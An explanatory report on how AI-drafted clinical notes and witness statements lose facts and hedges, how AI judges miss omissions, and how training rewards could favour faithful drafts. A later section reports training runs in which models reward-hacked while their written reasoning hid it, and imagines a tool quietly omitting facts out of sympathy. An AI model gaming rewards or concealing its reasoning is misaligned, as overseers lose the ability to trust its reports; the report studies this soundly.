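The splitting step can also lose a hedge. If the software turns "I think the ladder slipped" into the claim "The ladder slipped", a draft that dropped the same hedge will match it. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) kept whole sentences partly because breaking text into separate facts can drop or alter details. A checker that splits sentences should keep each hedge attached to its claim.

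A clinical note shouldn't try to include every claim made in a conversation, so the checker needs a way to decide which ones matter. Someone has to make the same decision for a witness statement, though fewer claims are safe to leave out.

### AI judges and missing facts

Many automated checks skip these steps and give an AI judge the transcript and the draft, then ask whether anything is wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) tested how well this works. The same team audited three commercial scribes, and their company, Composo, uses this kind of judge in its products.

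The researchers needed notes with known errors. They first considered clinicians' notes from two public collections of consultations, but an AI audit found material discrepancies with the transcript in all 98 notes it examined. One note recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis. A tool that scores well against such notes may have copied their mistakes.

They instead used AI models to list the facts in each transcript and repair the notes to match. They then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. The main test used 293 copies with an omission, 202 with an addition or alteration, and 112 of the repaired notes.

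The researchers tried eight versions of a judge based on an OpenAI model. The versions differed in whether they checked only for support or also for completeness, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the researchers asked them once or eight times. For each pair of notes, the judge succeeded if it rated the flawed copy below the correct one, and a tie counted as half a success, so guessing would give 50%.

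The eight versions of the judge succeeded on 79% to 94% of the pairs with an added or altered fact, but on 50% to 63% of the pairs with a missing fact. The omission results are even less useful in practice, because a clinic has no correct copy to compare with. When given one note at a time, the version that scored best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct notes. Two other versions caught about 40% of the omissions, but wrongly flagged almost a third of the correct notes.

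A Gemini model was also much better at catching additions and alterations than omissions, although one version of it caught 20% of the notes with an omission while flagging only 2% of the correct ones.

### Does the wording of the prompt help?

Composo's own judge had an instruction that "Omissions are NOT errors". Fox and colleagues compared this prompt with two other versions.

| Instruction about omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
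|---|---|---|
| Omissions are not errors | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| No mention of omissions | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Report clinically significant omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Adding a good instruction helped, but just removing the bad one did not. A buyer should therefore ask what instructions about omissions a checking tool's prompt contains, since a supplier could truthfully advertise a "faithfulness" score from a judge that ignores them. Even with the best wording, the judge missed about three-quarters of the flawed notes. The researchers also used software to search for better prompts, but none of the gains held up on new notes at the judge's normal settings.

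Fox and colleagues think the judges fail because an omission leaves nothing in the draft to look up in the transcript. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, because the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors. However, they caught only a quarter to a third of either, and their task was different.

### What recovered the omissions

To give the model something to look for, Fox and colleagues built a system that first lists the facts in the transcript without access to the draft. It then grades each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, and separately checks whether it appears in the draft.

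Both the list and the separate questions helped. On notes held back for testing, an ordinary judge ranked 57% of the omission pairs correctly. Adding the list to its prompt while still asking for one overall score raised this to 63%. Checking each fact separately raised it to 79%.

Recall, the share of listed facts that a note covers, was nearly useless for warning of omissions, because a typical list had about 38 facts and losing one hardly changes the score. Correct notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. Flagging any note that lacked even one critical fact worked much better.

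They also found that one prompt from their automated search worked well once the model had more room to reason. That prompt, too, told the model to list the facts and then check each one.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged | Cost per note | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact, its importance and a quotation |
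| Single prompt with more reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score below 10 |

The cheaper method, a single prompt, catches more notes with omissions, but it gives reviewers only a low score, so they have to reread everything. The more expensive method can point them to a specific omission, such as a missing allergy. Neither method caught half of the notes with omissions, although the single prompt caught 59% of those where the missing fact was critical.

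Checking for missing facts can also make a tool worse at finding invented ones. The more expensive system's coverage score correctly ranked only 66% of pairs with an addition or alteration, below all eight ordinary judges, because adding a false sentence doesn't reduce recall. A clinic that used it would need a separate check that what the draft says is supported.

Both methods almost always missed an omission when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, the allergy list might omit aspirin while the plan mentions avoiding it because of an allergy. A nurse who reads only the list won't learn about the allergy. In 57 cases of this kind, the separate checks flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

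The error rates changed on notes from commercial scribes. The separate checks flagged 52% of the notes with a verified omission and 22% of those in which the earlier audit had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed, but a clinic would still have to deal with them. With an adjusted threshold, the single prompt caught 32% of the notes with a verified omission, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Each clinic would need to set the threshold using its own notes.

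The researchers selected ten cases in which the separate checks disagreed with an ordinary judge, and a physician sided with the checks in all ten. But the physician was one of the paper's authors, and no outside clinician has confirmed that a note should contain the removed facts.

The grading criteria are also medical, so the system could easily miss the loss of "I might have been rushing". An accident statement would need a different definition of "critical" that covers causes, admissions and doubts.

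### Helping reviewers find omissions

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings help human reviewers. The software scores each source sentence for importance and for whether the draft covers it, then highlights those that seem important and missing. It uses labelled examples to set the thresholds so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of the omissions, such as 15%.

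Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of AI summaries, about half of them with software that highlights omissions. Without the software, they found 50.4% of the omissions, even though they had the source in front of them. With it, they found 60.3% themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. Including the omissions that only the software highlighted, the total was 79.0%. The reviews took about 11 minutes either way.

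This is encouraging, but the 79% measures what reached the reviewers' screens, not whether they corrected the summaries. Another AI model decided what counted as an omission, and clinicians can disagree about this. On one small set of consultation notes, the software missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's standard and 21.0% by another's.

Highlighting also becomes less useful as the source gets longer. To meet the 15% target, the software highlighted 29% of the sentences in consultations but 62% to 72% in three sets of longer documents, so much that a reviewer might as well read the whole source.

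To reduce this burden, Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a doctor would consider important enough to include in the summary. Their software checks the 100 highest-ranked sentences against an AI summary, at a cost of 3 to 13 cents. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten warnings for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, compared with 3.3 for a system that used a language model to judge importance.

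Doctors' past choices are a sensible guide to what other doctors need. But if doctors have routinely left out patients' doubts, software trained on their summaries will learn to treat doubts as unimportant.

Other software repairs the draft automatically. The method in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* lists the medical concepts in a transcript, finds those missing from the note, and has a language model add them using quotations from the conversation. This raised recall by up to 7 percentage points. But the software treats a concept as present if its name appears anywhere in the note, so a note that wrongly lists swelling as "denied" would pass. The model also has to add each missing item as a "short factual sentence", which could turn "I might have been rushing" into "The worker was rushing".

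### Links, kept drafts and audits

Reviewers can check a draft faster if each sentence links to the part of the recording it came from. The drafting model can cite a numbered transcript turn for each sentence, and software can use the time stamps to play the matching audio. A reviewer who clicks on "The ladder slipped" would hear the worker say "I think", which the draft left out. The link should lead to the audio and not just the transcript, since the speech recogniser may have made a mistake.

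A model can link a sentence to a passage that mentions the right subject but doesn't support the sentence, so the reviewer has to listen to the passage. Reviewers also can't use these links to find what the draft leaves out. Software could partly fix this by highlighting every passage in the transcript that no sentence cites. In the ladder example, it would highlight "I might have been rushing."

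A simple program can check whether a draft keeps the speaker's hedges and negations. It searches the transcript for words such as "think", "might", "about", "not" and "never", and looks for an equivalent in the matching part of the draft. The worker's three sentences contain four hedges and one negation, and the ladder draft contains none. The program has to compare matching passages, not just count hedges, or it would accept a draft that moved "I think" from the remark about the ladder to the one about rushing. A language model could handle less obvious wording by judging which of two matching sentences sounds more certain, as in the study by Belem and colleagues.

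An organisation that keeps the first AI drafts, as California requires of police, can also learn from what reviewers change. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected names, drug doses and details of tests, and reorganised long paragraphs into lists. Edits like these can show a tool's common mistakes, though not the ones reviewers miss.

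Random audits can find mistakes that everyone missed. An auditor picks signed records at random, listens to the recordings and compares them. If a share *p* of records contain a serious error, the chance that a sample of *n* records includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one record in a hundred contains an error, an audit of 100 records has a 63% chance of including at least one error, and an audit of 300 has a 95% chance. The auditor still has to recognise the error. An organisation that deletes recordings after 30 days has to choose its sample before then. Waiting for complaints would be a poor substitute, because people rarely complain about errors in their favour.

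| Check | Changes it can catch | Changes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signer reads the draft | Striking errors, soon after speaking | Small distortions, and omissions that suit the signer |
| Test each draft claim for support | Additions and contradictions | Omissions |
| Test each source claim for presence | Omissions | Additions, and facts that survive in the wrong place |
| Links to the audio | Additions, distortions and transcription errors | Omissions, unless the tool also shows uncited passages |
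| Hedge and negation check | A missing "I think" or "not" | Doubt in a pause or tone of voice |
| First draft kept | The reviewer's changes | The model's changes |
| Random audit against the audio | Any of these, in the records sampled | Errors in all the other records |

### What gets past every check

These checks cannot recover anything the recording missed, such as a nod or an answer given before the interviewer started recording. A draft can also pass them by accurately repeating whatever the speaker said in reply to a leading question. A slight bias toward one party may be invisible in any single record, so finding it requires a paired test of the tool.

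A draft can keep every claim and hedge and still mislead readers. Suppose the AI writes, "The worker may have been rushing. The worker thinks the ladder slipped. On most days it does not hurt that much." Precision and recall are both 100%, and every sentence links to the right audio. But the worker mentioned the ladder first, and the new order suggests the ladder slipped because they were rushing. The drafter can avoid this by keeping the worker's answers in their original order.

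## Training and instructing models to keep a faithful record

Checking finished drafts takes time and still misses many changes, so it would be better if the model kept the worker's "I think" in the first place. A developer can ask for this in the prompt or train the model to do it.

### Why training may favour smooth drafts

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then usually train it on people's preferences. Raters pick the better of two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the second model. This last step is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

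The weakness of this method for official records is that raters can tell within a minute which of two statements reads better, but have to listen to the recording to find out which is more faithful. "The ladder slipped. I am still in pain" is crisp and easy to follow, and a rater who never heard the worker would have no reason to mark it down.

There is decent evidence that people reward confident writing. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that an assertive tone distorted people's judgments of how many factual errors an answer contained. They also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty in the kind of preference data developers use for training. Similarly, heavy AI users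 in the essay trial by Abdulhai and colleagues were satisfied with essays that sounded less like them.

This evidence mostly concerns answers to questions, where a hedge expresses the model's own doubt and a reader might reasonably prefer a straight answer. Raters also sometimes have the source. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's raters could read the Reddit post that each summary described. But reading a Reddit post takes a minute or two, much less time than listening to a medical consultation. The physicians at Davis who rated their own AI notes typically did so from memory.

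A developer could avoid raters and train the model to imitate notes by professionals, but those notes are also flawed. Fox and colleagues used AI to audit clinicians' notes in two public collections and found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies with the transcript per note in one and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind, and doubts recorded with too much certainty were the third most common. A model that imitated these notes perfectly would introduce the same kinds of discrepancies.

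### Instructions

An instruction takes almost no effort to try. A drafting prompt might read, "Keep every expression of doubt. Write 'not stated' where the speaker gave no answer. Do not supply causes."

Instructions like these help but aren't reliable. Asgari and colleagues greatly reduced major omissions by rewriting the prompt, but Belem and colleagues found that models often changed how certain a claim sounded even when told not to.

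Other parts of the prompt can also conflict with the instruction. A model that has to keep every hedge, fill every heading and stay under 200 words will have to break one of those rules, and the developer may not know which. It would help to tell the model which rule takes priority, for example that it should exceed the word limit rather than drop a hedge.

### Training on faithful and unfaithful pairs

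Preference training can work without human raters if the developer already knows which draft is better. For the ladder transcript, the faithful draft would be "The worker thinks the ladder slipped" and the unfaithful one "The ladder slipped". A common method, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(F) / π₀(F)) − log(π(U) / π₀(U))])

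Here π(F) and π(U) are the probabilities that the model in training would write the faithful and unfaithful drafts from the transcript, and π₀ gives the same probabilities before training. The square bracket measures how much training has favoured the faithful draft over the unfaithful one. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the faithful draft becomes more likely relative to the unfaithful one.

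This kind of training can remove a lot of errors. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had software rank a model's answers by accuracy, then trained the model on the resulting pairs. Its factual error rate was 58% lower than that of Llama 2's chat version in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions. However, the models are older than those a scribe would use today, and the task is different, because a record has to match what one person said rather than facts about the world.

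Good pairs are hard to make. To build their test of AI judges, Fox and colleagues tried to remove one fact completely from each of 126 notes, and only 71 of the edited notes passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the edited note no longer read naturally. A model trained on clumsy edits might learn only to avoid clumsy writing.

Hedges should be easier, because changing a word or two is often enough. But the pairs need to include unfaithful drafts that add doubt as well as ones that remove it. Otherwise the model could learn to put "may" in every sentence, and a witness who was certain would sound unsure.

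### Rewarding supported claims

A developer can let the model write its own drafts and have a checker score them, instead of preparing pairs. The simplest reward is the share of claims in the draft that the source supports. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) tried a reward of this type in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, and the summaries became considerably more faithful and more concise.

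Conciseness is usually good in a summary, but a model rewarded only for making supported claims has no reason to include one that might be marked unsupported. The table scores four drafts of the worker's statement, using the four details in the source that a reader needs. The last column combines precision (P, the share of claims that are supported) and recall (R, the share of the four details kept) as 2PR / (P + R).

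| Draft | Claims supported | Details kept | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The worker talked about a ladder." | 1 of 1 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0% |
| "The worker thinks the ladder slipped." | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 40% |
| All four details, plus an invented time of day | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 89% |
| All four details and nothing else | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 100% |

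A reward based only on whether claims are supported gives the useless first draft the same score as the perfect one, and a higher score than the third, which has everything the insurer needs and one mistake. A stricter reward, given only when every claim in a draft passes, makes this worse. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, a draft with one claim earns the reward 95% of the time, a draft with ten claims earns it 60% of the time, and a draft with thirty earns it 21% of the time.

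The reward can also make a draft sound less certain than the speaker did. If the worker had said, "The ladder slipped," a checker could accept "The ladder may have slipped," because the first statement implies the second. The checker would need to reject drafts that express either more or less certainty than the source.

### Rewarding completeness

Adding completeness to the reward should remove the incentive to say little. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) had language models grade summaries on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, then used the grades for preference training. The resulting model was based on the smaller Llama 3, and people preferred its summaries to those of a Llama 3 model nearly ten times its size. This is encouraging, although a summary that people prefer could still fail a check against a recording.

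Someone also has to decide which details count. Fox and colleagues asked two leading models to grade how much various details mattered, and the models hardly agreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With written criteria, two models reached 0.66, though this was a different pair grading different details. A developer who asks a model to reward "important" facts without such criteria would be training on something close to noise.

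An ordinary AI judge would be a poor source of this reward because it catches so few omissions. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the draft for each one works better, and the listing seems reliable. In a test on invented consultations, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human writers had listed. The method also takes less work per draft in training than in a clinic, because the developer can list a transcript's facts once and use the list to score hundreds of drafts.

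Fox and colleagues tested these methods as checks on finished notes but did not train a model with them. Training could expose weaknesses that testing did not, because a model that produces many drafts tends to produce some with errors the checker doesn't detect, and training then rewards those drafts. For example, both methods tend to accept a fact that appears in the wrong part of a note, so rewarding a model with them would do little to teach it to put each fact where readers will look for it.

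### Why a preference is harder to train away

A reward can train a model to keep a speaker's hedges, whoever the speaker is. If the model drops "might" from landlords' statements more often than from tenants', each of those drafts is wrong on its own, so training with a good enough checker would eventually remove both the errors and the difference between the two groups.

It is harder to train a model to choose fairly between drafts that are all acceptable. Suppose a short note has room for only one minor detail, and the model includes the tenant's prompt phone call when the tenant is speaking but the landlord's slow reply when the landlord is. Each note is accurate, and a checker would give each full marks, because the bias appears only when the notes are compared. Betley and colleagues say that reinforcement learning may not easily prevent value leakage in general, because there is no single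 right answer to reward and nobody can measure the bias from one output. They add that models differ in how much they leak, so some training methods may already help.

One possible solution is to reward drafts in pairs of groups. The developer would have the model write several drafts from the transcript with the tenant named as the speaker and several with the landlord, then score them as follows:

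reward = average faithfulness − λ × |*m*(tenant) − *m*(landlord)|

Here *m* is the average of a measurable feature of the drafts, such as how firmly they state the speaker's account, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The faithfulness term is essential because without it, a model that kept 92% of tenants' hedges and 80% of landlords' could avoid the penalty by keeping fewer of the tenants' hedges.

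A bigger problem is that, with only eight drafts for each speaker, the standard error of that 12-point gap would be about 17 points, so the penalty would mostly reflect chance. A developer would have to average over many disputes. The penalty could also teach the model to write nearly identical drafts for everyone, which would reduce the gap but could erase real differences between speakers.

Researchers have tried penalties and training methods of this kind on other tasks. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2020), Po-Sen Huang and colleagues at DeepMind swapped the country, occupation or name in a prompt and penalised differences in how the model represented the two versions internally. The tone of the model's writing then varied less between such versions, with little loss of quality. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning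 in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to prompts containing a biasing hint, such as the user's own opinion, with the reasoning it had given without the hint. This cut biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks with the same kind of hint, but by only 37% on average for other kinds.

Neither experiment involved a record of anyone's words, but the second would be easy to adapt. The developer would have the model draft a statement from a transcript that doesn't identify the speaker's role, then train it to write the same statement when the role is given. The drop from 86% to 37% suggests that training on transcripts of tenants and landlords might help much less with transcripts of workers and employers.

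Another method changes the model's internal activity while it runs. Betley and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that models in realistic hiring tests favoured female and Black candidates without mentioning this in their reasoning. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help. This fits with the result of the instruction to grade fairly, which worked on Claude Code but not on Codex. Removing the internal signals for race and gender worked much better. It is less clear that sympathy for an injured worker has a signal that can be isolated and removed as easily.

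Even a perfect penalty for biased wording would miss bias in how hard a model works. In an exploratory test, Betley and colleagues found that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. An AI agent preparing a claim file might search longer for one side's documents, yet describe everything it found fairly.

### Google's accidental penalty

A developer might also be tempted to penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions favouring someone. Google has reported a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

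Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The shortcuts were reward hacks, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

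*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In a training run with such a penalty, the model mentioned hacking less but hacked more, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that it was improving. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused more hacking, because models may take more shortcuts as training goes on anyway. The run was also small and not part of any model that Google released.

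A model's reasoning can become misleading even if nobody sets out to change it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with a common training penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

If a drafting tool's reasoning includes a line such as "the worker could lose their home, so I will leave this out", that line is about the most useful evidence an auditor could find. Penalising it in training might teach the model to stop writing such lines while still leaving the information out of the draft. It is safer to reward or penalise only the draft, although the reasoning may not mention the bias even if it is never penalised.

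### What developers' rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version in October 2026, built around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

"Faithfulness" here means faithfulness to what the people instructing the model want, and they may not want a faithful record. An insurer who asks for the worker's exact account does want one. But when a union official asks for the strongest possible statement, following the request is different from keeping a faithful record, and the model has to rely on the other values to decide what to write.

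Those values mostly favour accuracy. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes the model being truthful about its actions and uncertainty, and care includes following professional norms and doing reliable work. The model should also approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and should not infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear. A model would break this rule if it softened the worker's admission because it guessed that the worker would be grateful.

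The Spec also opposes secret changes made out of kindness. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue on their own. By this reasoning, a model should not adjust a compensation claim because it thinks injured workers deserve more.

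Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgment than OpenAI's rules do. Mowshowitz sees this as the main contrast between the two and thinks the contrast has grown. But the constitution is very strict about honesty. It rules out even white lies, and it counts as deception any false impression created by selective emphasis or technically true statements. Claude may choose what to emphasise out of compassion, provided that nobody is misled, a condition that "I am still in pain" would not meet.

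The constitution's honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts, so Claude can write a persuasive essay on request without lying. The rules still seem to apply to a witness statement, because a model that presents its draft as a record of what the witness said is making a claim about the witness's words. Someone could argue that the statement is exempt too, since it is the witness's assertion and not Claude's, but that argument is much stronger for a letter that everyone knows is advocacy.

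Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution shows how the models actually behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be as even-handed about Anthropic as about anyone else, but Betley and colleagues found that Claude models leaned towards Anthropic in several tests.

### Refusing, flagging or asking

Suppose the worker reads the faithful draft, realises that "I might have been rushing" could defeat the claim, and asks the AI to delete it. Both companies' rules weigh against quietly complying, but refusing to help at all would leave a frightened person with no statement. It is better for the AI to refuse only the deletion, explain why, and offer to add anything else the worker wants to say about the sentence, marked as a later addition.

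If nobody has asked for a change, the AI can leave the sentence as it is and ask, "This statement records that you might have been rushing. Is that what you meant?" But flagging only damaging admissions may invite the worker to withdraw them. A fair tool would also question claims that help the worker but sound firmer than they did in the recording, and it would ask an employer the same questions.

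Asking the speaker is best when the words themselves are unclear, as "most days" is. Mowshowitz describes similar guidance in the new Spec, under which the model should ask for clarification when needed and check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. The model has to ask while the speaker is still available. An ambient scribe that drafts its note after the patient goes home can only leave a visible question for the clinician.

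The worker may have no say in this. OpenAI lets developers direct how their applications behave within limits it sets, so a company that sells interview software to insurers could switch off follow-up questions to save a few minutes per claim.
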